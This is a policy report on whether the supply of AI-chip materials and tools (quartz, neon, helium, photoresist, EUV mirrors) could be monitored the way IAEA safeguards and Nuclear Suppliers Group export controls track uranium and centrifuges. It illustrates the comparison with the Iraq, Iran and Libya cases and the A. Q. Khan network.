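# Could the materials behind AI chips be monitored like uranium? Quartz, gases, photoresists and EUV optics compared with fissile material control

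## The chip materials in question and the comparison with uranium

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training or running artificial intelligence models. Making one requires unusual materials and machines, several of which come from only one or two companies or countries. This report covers ultrapure quartz, process gases such as neon and helium, photoresist (a light-sensitive film) and the mirrors inside the most advanced chip-printing machines.

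Interest in monitoring chip materials grew out of interest in monitoring the chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that computing hardware, or "compute", is the part of AI that a regulator can most easily find, count and withhold, because chips are physical objects while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Some proposals reach further back along the supply chain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would also monitor the machines that print chips, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists silicon wafers among the materials that governments could restrict. Much of this thinking draws on the precedent of uranium, which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have tracked for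 decades. Whether that precedent applies to quartz or photoresist depends a good deal on what those materials do in the factory.

### From quartz to packaged chip

Chipmaking starts with silicon that chemical plants have already refined to very high purity. A crystal grower melts it at more than 1,400 °C in a crucible of high-purity quartz, dips a seed crystal into the melt and slowly draws it upward while it turns. The silicon solidifies below the seed as one long cylindrical crystal, the ingot. The quartz must be pure because a less pure crucible would leach contaminants into the melt, as the American Ceramic Society explains. NSDPI's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* (2025), a University of Virginia survey of 18 materials, mistakenly calls high-purity quartz the principal raw material for silicon, when it is the material of the crucible. A trace of the crucible does enter the crystal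 as oxygen, at about 20 parts per million according to MKS's *Single Crystal Silicon Wafer Manufacturing*. The crucible lasts for one production campaign and is then discarded. The Quartz Corp's *The making of a solar wafer* gives a life of roughly eight ingots over 400 hours, but that figure is for solar silicon and may not hold for chips.

A saw cuts the ingot into wafers, thin discs that are 300 mm across in advanced factories. The wafers then go to a chip factory, or fab, which builds the circuits on them layer by layer. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes the cycle. One tool deposits a thin film on the wafer and another coats it with photoresist. A lithography machine uses ultraviolet light to project the pattern from a plate, called a reticle or photomask, onto the resist at a smaller size. The light changes how easily the resist dissolves, so a chemical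 wash removes part of it and leaves a stencil. Etching tools cut away the material that the stencil leaves bare, ion beams may adjust how the exposed silicon conducts, and the fab strips off all the remaining resist. The fab repeats this cycle, with fresh photoresist, for every printed layer. A chip has dozens of layers, and the full process takes thousands of steps and can last more than three months.

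Fabs use gases at several points in this cycle. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the older kind, gets its light from excimer lasers. These run on mixtures of argon, krypton, xenon, neon and a halogen, according to SPIE, the optics society. Neon makes the laser more efficient, and fabs have typically vented it after use, although the American Chemistry Council describes a system that captures and recycles it. Fabs also use fluorinated gases for etching and for cleaning the tools. The EPA, the American environmental regulator, estimates that between 10 and 80 per cent of these gases pass through the tool chambers without reacting. Helium, which does not react, carries heat away from the wafer and then escapes unless the fab recovers it.

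Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest features with light of 13.5 nanometres and directs it with mirrors, whereas older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use lenses. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* notes that even a 3-nanometre chip from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced processors, needs EUV on only a handful of critical layers, so the most modern chips still depend on DUV machines and their laser gases. The optics wear slowly and can print many wafers. Powers (2023), in *Revitalization through refurbishment*, reports that about 95 per cent of the lithography systems ASML sold in the preceding 30 years were still active. Most of those are DUV machines or older types, since EUV entered volume production only around 2019, so the figure is better evidence of how long ASML's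 machines last in general than of how long an EUV mirror lasts.

In the last stage, packaging, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into dies, and assembly machines mount each die on a substrate, a small baseboard whose metal layers carry signals in and out. The insulating film between those layers is one of the few specialised inputs that stay in the finished product. An AI chip needs more at this stage than an ordinary processor because it shares its package with stacks of fast memory. In Rubin, the 2026 design from the American chip company NVIDIA, one package holds two processor dies with a total of 336 billion transistors and up to 288 gigabytes of memory in stacks twelve dies high. The memory dies are also cut from silicon wafers that have gone through repeated deposition, exposure and etching, so a single AI chip requires most of these inputs for both its processor dies and its memory dies.

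Someone who took that package apart would find the silicon, the metal and the insulating film. The resist, the gases and the crucible would be gone, and the mirrors would be in use on other wafers.

### Two versions of the uranium analogy

Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate this lighter isotope from the heavier one. Uranium needs only a little enrichment to fuel a reactor but much more to make a bomb.

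In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare AI development with uranium processing. Miners and mills turn ore into yellowcake, which enrichment plants turn into low or highly enriched uranium. Similarly, fabs turn raw materials into chips, which are used to train models below or above some level of capability. Both processes are long, expensive and possible to monitor, and both yield products with peaceful and dangerous uses. On this reading, chips correspond to uranium, but a footnote corrects this by explaining that chips do the processing and data is the material they process. Sastry and colleagues therefore compare a single AI chip to a centrifuge, and a data centre to an enrichment plant.

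*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that governments should treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium because the amount of compute largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences a weapon's yield. In this comparison, chip fabrication, which is intricate and expensive, corresponds to uranium enrichment.

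Whether chips are more like fissile material or centrifuges affects what one would copy from nuclear practice. If they are like fissile material, the natural approach is to account for every unit and raise an alarm when some go missing. If they are like centrifuges, inspectors also have to know what the machines are producing.

If AI chips are compared to centrifuges, photoresist and quartz correspond to supplies for the factory that builds the centrifuges. If chips are compared to fissile material, the two materials correspond to consumables at the enrichment plant. The comparison needs adjusting for such materials, but Hendrycks and colleagues extend their proposal to "the components used to manufacture" AI chips without doing so. A few tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium missing from a store would give a bomb-maker most of what they lack. A missing drum of photoresist is useful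 only to someone who already has a working fab, and that fab could equally use it to make phone processors.

Sastry and colleagues note other limits to the comparison. Chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at ports will not pick them up. A capable model also has a much wider range of uses than enriched uranium. And if a developer publishes a trained model, others can run it with far less compute than it took to train, which has no obvious parallel in the nuclear case. They think compute has the advantage in one respect, because parts of its supply chain are more concentrated. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, keeps a list of dual-use goods that matter for nuclear programmes. Each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in the chip supply chain have only one.

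### Concentration, substitutability and verifiability

That last argument rests on concentration, the share of world supply that the largest firms or countries hold, which is the easiest of the three tests to quantify. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. NSDPI follows the US Department of Justice in calling anything above 1,800 highly concentrated. For advanced photomasks, Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* gives shares of 53 per cent for Japan, 40 for the United States and 7 for Taiwan, based on data from about 2021. The index by country is therefore 53² + 40² + 7², or 4,458.

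These figures are less certain than they look. The Emerging Technology Observatory, whose supply-chain data Lin uses, assigns each firm's sales to the country where its ultimate parent is headquartered. A Japanese company's plant in South Korea therefore counts as Japanese, even though the South Korean government is the one that could stop its shipments. NSDPI instead uses customs records, which combine photoresist with other photographic chemicals and high-purity quartz with ordinary industrial quartz. Shares also change over time. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors* reports that Chinese toolmakers gained ground in etching, deposition and polishing equipment between 2019 and 2024, while lithography remained a critical constraint for China.

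Substitutability is how quickly, and at what cost, a user can switch to another supplier, material or process. It can be high or low in a concentrated market. Japanese firms held 88 per cent of the market for wafer handlers, the robots that move wafers between tools, which puts the index above 7,700. But the technology is relatively simple, and Lin notes that companies in the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China also make it, so they could probably expand if Japan stopped selling. By contrast, Selim, in *IDTechEx Looks at Why Sustainable Helium Use is Needed*, finds no viable alternative to helium for cooling wafers, and having more countries sell the gas would not change that.

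Chipmakers can often work around a missing material or tool, but at a higher cost. A fab without EUV machines can print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with DUV, but at the 7-nanometre generation this takes up to 34 patterning steps, compared with nine for EUV, according to Tom's Hardware. Time matters as much as money. A fab must test any new material for months or years before using it on wafers for sale, so an alternative supplier may be of little help in the meantime.

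The third test is verifiability, meaning whether an outsider can establish how much of an input exists, where it went and what it was used to make. Having few producers helps, though less than it first appears. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that monitoring chip production is feasible because TSMC dominates advanced packaging, three firms make the stacked memory and ASML alone makes EUV machines. This reasoning seems sound for chips and machines, because they are discrete objects that inspectors can count as they leave a small number of factories. An EUV machine, which is about the size of a bus, does well on all three tests.

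For materials a fab uses up, the same reasoning works only up to the point of sale. With few sellers, an inspector has few sets of sales records to check, and these show who bought the material but not what the buyer made with it. Anywhere from a tenth to four-fifths of an etching gas passes through the tool unreacted, so the quantity purchased is a poor guide to how many wafers were etched and does not indicate whether they carried AI chips.

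### Four aims that "control" can mean

Proposals to control or monitor chip inputs also differ in purpose, and an input that suits one purpose may be nearly useless for another.

Denying an input means keeping it from a particular buyer. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) recommended denying China advanced lithography machines and suggested extending this to photoresists, with licensing officers refusing by default. Denial requires the sellers to agree but doesn't require the buyer's consent, so supplier concentration is the most important test.

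Controls meant to slow a rival should be judged by the delay they cause. Even a leaky embargo may set the rival back years, though a complete one may achieve little if a replacement is ready. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governing compute may decide "not whether but *when*" certain capabilities become available. Consumables are particularly attractive targets for this purpose. Khan likens photoresists to ink cartridges for a printer. A country that loses access to new machines can keep running its old ones, but without photoresist its existing fabs lose capacity too. Advance warning weakens the controls because buyers can stockpile. Chinese customers did so ahead of tighter Dutch restrictions, buying an estimated 70 per cent of ASML's DUV immersion machines in 2024.

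Authorities can track who uses an input only if sales of it continue. Under the licensing scheme that Hendrycks and colleagues propose for chips, the seller tells the authorities what it is shipping, to whom, and what further transfers are planned, and ordinary trade continues. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a chain of custody in which each firm along the supply chain documents what it stores and passes on. Refusing sales undermines this tracking, because a refused customer has an incentive to buy through intermediaries or build its own supply, and either way it drops out of the records. Sastry and colleagues see this incentive in the American chip controls, which encourage a supply chain with no American inputs.

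Proving compliance with an agreement is the most demanding task. A state that has promised to cap the number of AI chips it makes has to satisfy others about both its declared fabs and any it might not have declared. Koopmanschap and Barten's standard requires all new chips in scope to enter monitored facilities, which a seller's records alone cannot establish. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists physical inspection of fabs as a separate measure, with human inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits. The inspected state must consent to these measures, and it has less reason to do so when the governments seeking consent are refusing to sell it the inputs. The nuclear system separates these roles, with the IAEA carrying out inspections and the countries that make sensitive equipment deciding whom to sell it to.

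## How inspectors account for uranium and look for undeclared enrichment

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, most countries have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and have agreed to let the IAEA check. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) counts only ten states without such a commitment. Five are the nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises, and the other five have joined no non-proliferation treaty.

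Each state that has made the promise signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the agreement applies to all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its control, including material the state has failed to declare. The state first reports everything it holds and then reports each change, normally within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. Full accounting begins after mining, once the uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich.

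The five nuclear-weapon states have a lighter arrangement. Each offers a list of facilities, and the IAEA chooses which ones to inspect. The group includes the United States and China, so neither has ever been subject to the full system, and an agreement on AI chips would need their consent more than any other country's.

Inspectors check whether all the material a state has declared is still there, and whether the state has any material or plants it has not declared. The original agreements gave them good tools for checking declared stocks but poor ones for finding hidden plants. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to these agreements that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. In 2024, 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force and 137 of those also had a protocol, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across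 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material.

### How much material, and how quickly

The IAEA plans its inspections around the significant quantity, roughly the amount of nuclear material at which it can no longer rule out that a state could make a bomb. This amount includes material that would be lost in processing, and it differs from a critical mass, the minimum that can sustain a chain reaction.

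The IAEA counts only the uranium-235 in enriched uranium. Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20 per cent uranium-235, and its significant quantity is 25 kg of that isotope, the amount in about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. For low-enriched uranium, the significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235, the amount in 1.5 tonnes of uranium enriched to 5 per cent.

Inspectors also need to find a loss in time to act on it. The IAEA estimates how long a state would take to turn each material into metal weapon parts, assuming the state has already built and tested everything else. The IAEA's 2001 glossary sets goals for detection time that roughly match those estimates. These goals apply to states where the IAEA has not yet concluded that there is no undeclared material, and it may allow itself more time in other states.

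| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal weapon parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | Three months |
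| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* traces these goals to figures that an advisory group gave the IAEA in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. Even monthly inspections could come too late, because the IAEA itself estimates that a state already holding highly enriched uranium metal could finish the weapon parts before the next inspection was due.

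### The material balance

For accounting purposes a plant consists of one or more material balance areas, and the operator keeps a running account of the nuclear material in each. At intervals, typically once a year, the operator measures everything on hand and compares the result with the books. The difference is the material unaccounted for:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

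Recorded uranium minus the uranium inspectors find should be zero in a store of fuel assemblies, which they can count one by one. The difference is almost never zero in an enrichment plant, where uranium flows through pipes as a gas. Scales and chemical analyses have errors, and some uranium stays behind in the equipment, where operators can only estimate it. The difference can even be negative, an apparent gain of uranium.

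Take a plant that handles 30 tonnes of uranium-235 a year, which is the content of 600 tonnes of uranium at 5 per cent. Suppose it starts the year with 2,000 kg of uranium-235, receives 30,000 kg, ships 29,900 kg and finishes with 1,980 kg. Then

2,000 + 30,000 − 29,900 − 1,980 = 120 kg

is missing on paper, more than one and a half significant quantities of low-enriched uranium. Whether anyone should worry depends on the measurement error. The 2022 glossary gives an expected standard deviation of 0.2 per cent for closing the balance at an enrichment plant. Applied to 30 tonnes, that is 60 kg. With no theft at all, errors of this size would produce a figure of 120 kg or more about 2 per cent of the time.

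The IAEA therefore has to choose a threshold above which it treats a discrepancy as suspicious. If it accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 99 kg, and the missing 120 kg triggers an inquiry. At a 1 per cent chance, the example given in the 2022 glossary, the threshold rises to about 140 kg and the same 120 kg does not trigger one. One argument for the lower rate is that, at 5 per cent, the IAEA would wrongly suspect one in 20 such plants every year on average.

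A real loss has to exceed the threshold by some margin, because measurement errors may happen to hide part of it. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the margin is another 1.645 standard deviations. Even with the more lenient 5 per cent threshold, the loss must therefore reach

(1.645 + 1.645) × 60 kg ≈ 197 kg

or 2.6 significant quantities. If the state took exactly one significant quantity, 75 kg, the balance would raise an alarm only about 35 per cent of the time. With the stricter threshold the chance falls to 14 per cent.

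Large plants are the hardest to check this way, because the error grows with throughput while the significant quantity stays at 75 kg. With an error of 0.2 per cent, the balance can reliably reveal the loss of one significant quantity only in plants that handle less than about 11 tonnes of uranium-235 a year. Plutonium losses are harder to detect, because the error the glossary gives for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, is 1 per cent. In a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, the balance alone can reliably reveal only losses of at least about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

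The IAEA based these percentages on operating experience from the 1970s, so a well-run modern plant may do better. Repeating the measurements averages out random errors but not systematic ones, such as a scale that always reads slightly low. Enrichment plants are at the low end of the range. The glossary's figure for separately stored waste is 25 per cent, which is probably a closer guide to an etching gas, because much of the gas leaves the tool unreacted.

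### Seals, cameras and unannounced visits

A state that knew these statistics could take a modest amount of uranium, leave the books accurate and hope that the loss would be mistaken for measurement error. It could also falsify the books to list the missing uranium as still present. The declared balance would then look normal, and inspectors would find the shortfall only by measuring the containers.

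Inspectors can't measure every container, so they choose some at random. The IAEA's basic formula for the number to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of containers, β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and D is the smallest number of containers that a state would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity. Suppose a store has 200 drums with 7.5 kg of uranium-235 in each. A state would have to empty ten of them to get 75 kg, and inspectors who want a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one empty drum must check 42. If each drum held 75 kg, emptying one would be enough, and they would have to check 180.

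The formula assumes that inspectors can recognise a tampered drum when they measure it. But a state could remove a little uranium from many drums, or replace the uranium with something less valuable. Inspectors therefore divide the sample among several methods. They use quick tests to spot drums that are mostly empty, and precise weighing and chemical analysis to find small shortfalls.

Inspectors rely on seals and cameras between visits. A seal closes a container with a loop of wire or optical fibre so that nobody can open it without leaving evidence. Some seals have a battery-powered circuit that logs each opening, while others carry unique markings that inspectors check later. The contents don't have to be measured again unless the seal is broken. A broken seal does not prove that anyone removed anything, since staff may have damaged it by accident. Seals do little against a state that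 moves uranium between plants so that inspectors count it twice. To counter this, the IAEA can inspect both plants at once or arrive at short notice on a random date.

A more basic limit of accounting is that it covers only recorded uranium. An operator could bring undeclared uranium into a declared enrichment plant, enrich it and remove it, and the declared account would still balance. An operator could also enrich declared uranium further than the state has reported without changing the quantity of uranium-235 in the plant.

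To find either, inspectors have to see the cascades, the groups of connected centrifuges that enrich the uranium, without giving much warning. The standard agreement requires a week's notice for routine inspections of plants with uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less, and 24 hours for plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium. A week may be long enough to remove the evidence. The agreement also lets the IAEA carry out some routine inspections unannounced, and for centrifuge plants with a declared level of up to 5 per cent the IAEA uses a procedure called limited frequency unannounced access. Inspectors enter the cascade area at short notice, look at the equipment, take measurements and samples, and check the seals. The procedure also has to protect the design of the centrifuges, which would be valuable to competitors and to anyone planning to build their own plant.

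The agreements cap how much routine inspection a plant must accept. For a plant handling 600 tonnes of uranium a year enriched to 5 per cent, the formula allows up to 700 person-days a year, or a little over two full-time inspectors. The IAEA often needs less, but this is still a heavy commitment for one industrial site.

### Radiation, isotope ratios and dust

Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, which makes them easier for inspectors to identify and measure. Each isotope emits gamma rays of characteristic energies, so a detector held against a closed container can identify the isotopes inside and estimate the enrichment. Plutonium also emits neutrons on its own, and inspectors can count them to estimate how much is present. Uranium emits far fewer, so inspectors expose it to a neutron source and count the neutrons from the fissions that follow. Used reactor fuel in a storage pool gives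 off a faint blue glow, which lets an inspector with a special viewer distinguish it from dummy fuel.

Inspectors can tell whether uranium has been enriched, and how far, from its isotope ratio. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and ordinary chemical processing leaves that share almost unchanged, so a sample with a higher share has been enriched. Laboratories measure the ratio with mass spectrometers, which sort atoms by weight and can work with less than a millionth of a gram.

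This sensitivity makes environmental sampling possible. An inspector wipes a wall or a machine with ultraclean cotton and sends the swipe to a laboratory, where analysts pick out particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. They measure the particles one at a time because an average over the whole swipe could hide a few grains of highly enriched uranium among thousands of ordinary ones. If a plant has declared enrichment to 5 per cent and some of its dust is at 60 per cent, the state has to explain why. The dust remains after production stops, so a swipe can also reveal past work.

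Contamination is the main weakness of swipe sampling. Inspectors can bring particles in on their sleeves, so sampling teams work in pairs and swipe their own hands and clothing first. Particles can also arrive on second-hand equipment. Inspectors can learn little from a swipe about how much uranium is present, so they still rely on the material accounts for that.

None of the chip materials has an equivalent of the isotope ratio. Neon from a laser used to print AI chips is the same as neon from one used to print phone chips.

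### Finding plants that nobody has declared

Inspectors can take swipe samples only in places they can reach. Under the comprehensive agreements, routine inspections cover agreed "strategic points" in declared plants. The IAEA can ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it must first consult the state and get its agreement to the extra access.

Iraq exposed this weakness. Baker reports that it nearly developed nuclear weapons despite having a comprehensive agreement and regular inspections. The extent of the programme became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War. Baker finds that the older system repeatedly missed undeclared plants, although each weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. The inspectors in Iraq mostly did the job they were given, but the system was designed around declared plants, and a material balance at those plants could not have revealed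 a separate programme using other uranium.

The Additional Protocol was the main response. A state with one must tell the IAEA about its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, the factories that make certain nuclear equipment, and its exports of such equipment. Inspectors can visit and take environmental samples at a much wider range of places, with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site for another inspection. The state may ask for "managed access", which lets it protect commercial secrets or sensitive designs as long as inspectors can still establish that the site has no undeclared nuclear activity.

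The IAEA may not use the protocol to mechanically or systematically check everything a state reports. It also can't sample air, water and soil across a wide area to look for an unknown plant until its board has approved the method and the procedures.

The protocol's closest parallel to monitoring quartz or photoresist is its rule on exports of heavy water and nuclear-grade graphite, two non-nuclear materials that certain reactors use to make plutonium. Nuclear-grade graphite is defined by its density and its purity (better than five parts per million of boron equivalent), and states must report exports of it when one country receives more than 30 tonnes in 12 months. If the IAEA asks, the importing state must confirm the delivery. The IAEA can therefore track large sales of an ultrapure industrial material between countries, much as a customs authority would, without trying to account for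 every kilogram the buyer holds.

Finding a hidden plant usually starts with information from outside the inspection system. Baker describes voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, which have their own spies and satellites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that the IAEA also routinely uses satellite images to check what states have told it and to plan inspections. Purchases of centrifuge parts, which exporting countries license, can provide another lead. Inspectors contribute mainly by visiting suspect sites to find out what is there.

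The newer system has a good record. Baker found that, as of 2023, it had no known major failure in states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, and that it had detected every known attempt at a serious violation. This is evidence in its favour, but there were at most a few such attempts. The record would also omit any undeclared plant that nobody has found, and a government that intends to cheat has a good reason not to sign the protocol.

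### Iran's uranium since June 2025

In Iran, inspectors knew how much highly enriched uranium the country had and then lost track of it. The IAEA estimated the stock at 440.9 kg as of 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign that day, and the United States joined it. *IAEA chief confirms inspections of Iran nuclear sites* (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, 2026) reports that Iran had enriched uranium to as much as 60 per cent and potentially had enough for ten weapons. Using the IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, gives about the same result: if the whole stock was at 60 per cent, it contained 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities.

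The bombing also prevented the first inspection of a new enrichment plant. Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that the attackers then bombed. Despite the declaration, the IAEA still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

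The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors from Iran at the end of June 2025 for their safety, its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council (Anadolu Ajansı, *UAEA'dan, "İran'da zenginleştirilmiş uranyumu doğrulamak için nükleer tesislere erişim" çağrısı*). Inspectors have since visited some sites, including the Bushehr nuclear power station, but Iran has not let them back into those that Israel and the United States bombed. Iran had already stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, so its case does not count against the record that Baker describes.

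A second war began on 28 February 2026 and further damaged nuclear sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In June an interim agreement between the United States and Iran provided for Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. Iran's foreign ministry said that no inspections of the bombed sites were planned. The next day Grossi said of the inspections, "This is going to happen," but five months later none had taken place.

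In June 2026 the IAEA told its members that it had no information on the stockpile and was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities", according to a confidential report described in Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). A month later Grossi said that the IAEA believed the stockpile was still at Iran's nuclear facilities, according to Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026), an interview published by a Russian state outlet. That may well be right, but some non-proliferation experts worry that Iran is moving the uranium to undeclared places. The IAEA has an opening stock to the nearest tenth of a kilogram but no closing stock, so it cannot calculate a material balance. Better scales or more sensitive swipe tests would not help without access to the uranium. Any agreement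 that relied on inspecting fabs would be just as exposed to a loss of access.

On 13 November 2026, Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that Iran said it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats. When the IAEA's board met on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the preceding quarter, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month, but by the November meeting it had been unable to check Iran's stock for seventeen months.

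## Export controls on enrichment equipment

Export licensing still works when a country shuts inspectors out, because the seller's government applies it before the goods leave. It is also a better precedent than uranium accounting for photoresist and lithography mirrors, which, like centrifuge parts, help make a product without becoming part of it.

Centrifuge parts last for years, as EUV mirrors do, so they are a better comparison for mirrors than for photoresist. A running fab has to keep buying consumables such as photoresist, and their nearest nuclear parallel is reactor fuel. In the 1950s and 1960s most countries could buy enriched uranium only from a major nuclear power such as the United States or the Soviet Union. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, recounts in his chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014) that the Netherlands, West Germany, Japan and others started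 centrifuge programmes, nominally to end this dependence. The United States briefly stopped taking orders in 1973, which made self-sufficiency seem even more important.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a more mixed record than some writers on AI suggest when they treat nuclear export controls as a model. Hendrycks and colleagues credit these controls with helping to make catastrophes from weapons of mass destruction rare. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) compares controls on wafers, EUV machines and advanced optics with the group's work.

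### How the Nuclear Suppliers Group works

The NPT forbids its members to sell nuclear material, or equipment made specially for producing it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under IAEA safeguards. India, which had not joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and showed that a buyer could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in London the next year to agree on common conditions of sale. Their meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments, according to its *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

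The Nuclear Suppliers Group published its first list in 1978. It covers nuclear material, reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and equipment "especially designed or prepared" for them. It is known as the trigger list because a sale triggers a requirement for safeguards in the buyer's country. In 1992 the group added a list of dual-use goods, which have ordinary industrial uses but could also contribute significantly to a weapons programme. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives machine tools and lasers as examples. The original dual-use list had 67 categories, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

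An EUV mirror would fit the trigger list's approach fairly well, since its maker designs it for one kind of machine. Photoresist looks more like a dual-use good. A supplier can't tell from either purchase which chips the buyer will make. The intended use of enrichment equipment is just as ambiguous, so the trigger list requires inspections, which let a supplier sell the equipment without guessing what the buyer will do with it.

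The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopts its guidelines by consensus, but they are not legally binding, and it has no formal secretariat or general budget. Each government decides on licences under its own law. When one refuses a dual-use sale, it notifies the others, and they must consult it before approving a similar sale. This makes it harder for a buyer to try one country after another until one approves the sale. Under guidelines revised in 2011, the group also asks members to be especially cautious about sensitive exports to a country if several governments have refused sales to buyers there.

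No list can include everything a weapons programme might buy, so in 2004 the group adopted a "catch-all" rule, which gives governments a basis for blocking the sale of an unlisted item if the buyer may intend it for nuclear weapons. In 2008 the group loosened its rules to allow sales to India's safeguarded civil plants, although India had prompted the group's creation and was still outside the NPT.

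### Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and Libya

Governments first tried to keep centrifuge designs secret. The United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands have had an understanding on secrecy since 1960. That year, staff at the US Atomic Energy Commission warned that classification could limit only the spread of the latest advances and recommended safeguards on centrifuge exports as well, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*.

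The understanding did not stop A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor. In 1975 he stole designs and information about suppliers. That August, Pakistan began buying parts from European firms that supplied Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The trigger list came three years later. American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch authorities not to arrest Khan so they could keep watching him.

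He later turned his purchasing network into a sales business. openDemocracy reports that in 1987 Iranian officials met the network in a Dubai hotel and paid about $3 million for designs. Iran then struggled to build centrifuges from parts it bought on its own, and in 1993 it agreed to buy machines and parts from the network. Western governments may have known of Iran's programme by January 1991, but the public learned of the enrichment plant at Natanz only in 2002, when an Iranian exile group revealed it.

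Iran built on its purchases to produce centrifuges at home. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges by 2014. The 2015 nuclear deal required Iran to report many of its nuclear-related purchases to an oversight body, which Baker describes as a special case. This made Iran's imports easier to track, but it no longer needed to import whole centrifuges.

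Libya placed a much larger order, for a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* estimates that the plant needed about a million parts. A factory in Malaysia made many of them, and the network shipped them through Dubai. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Spies exposed the Libyan deal. The CIA had penetrated the Malaysian factory, and satellites tracked a shipment to Dubai, where the network relabelled it "used machinery" and moved it to a German-owned ship, the BBC China, Sanger and Bonner reported in the New York Times. American and Italian authorities removed the cargo at Taranto in October 2003, and Libya renounced its weapons programme that December. A phone call from the US secretary of state to Pakistan's president at the end of January 2004 ended A. Q. Khan's career, according to a talk published by the Carnegie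 Council (2006).

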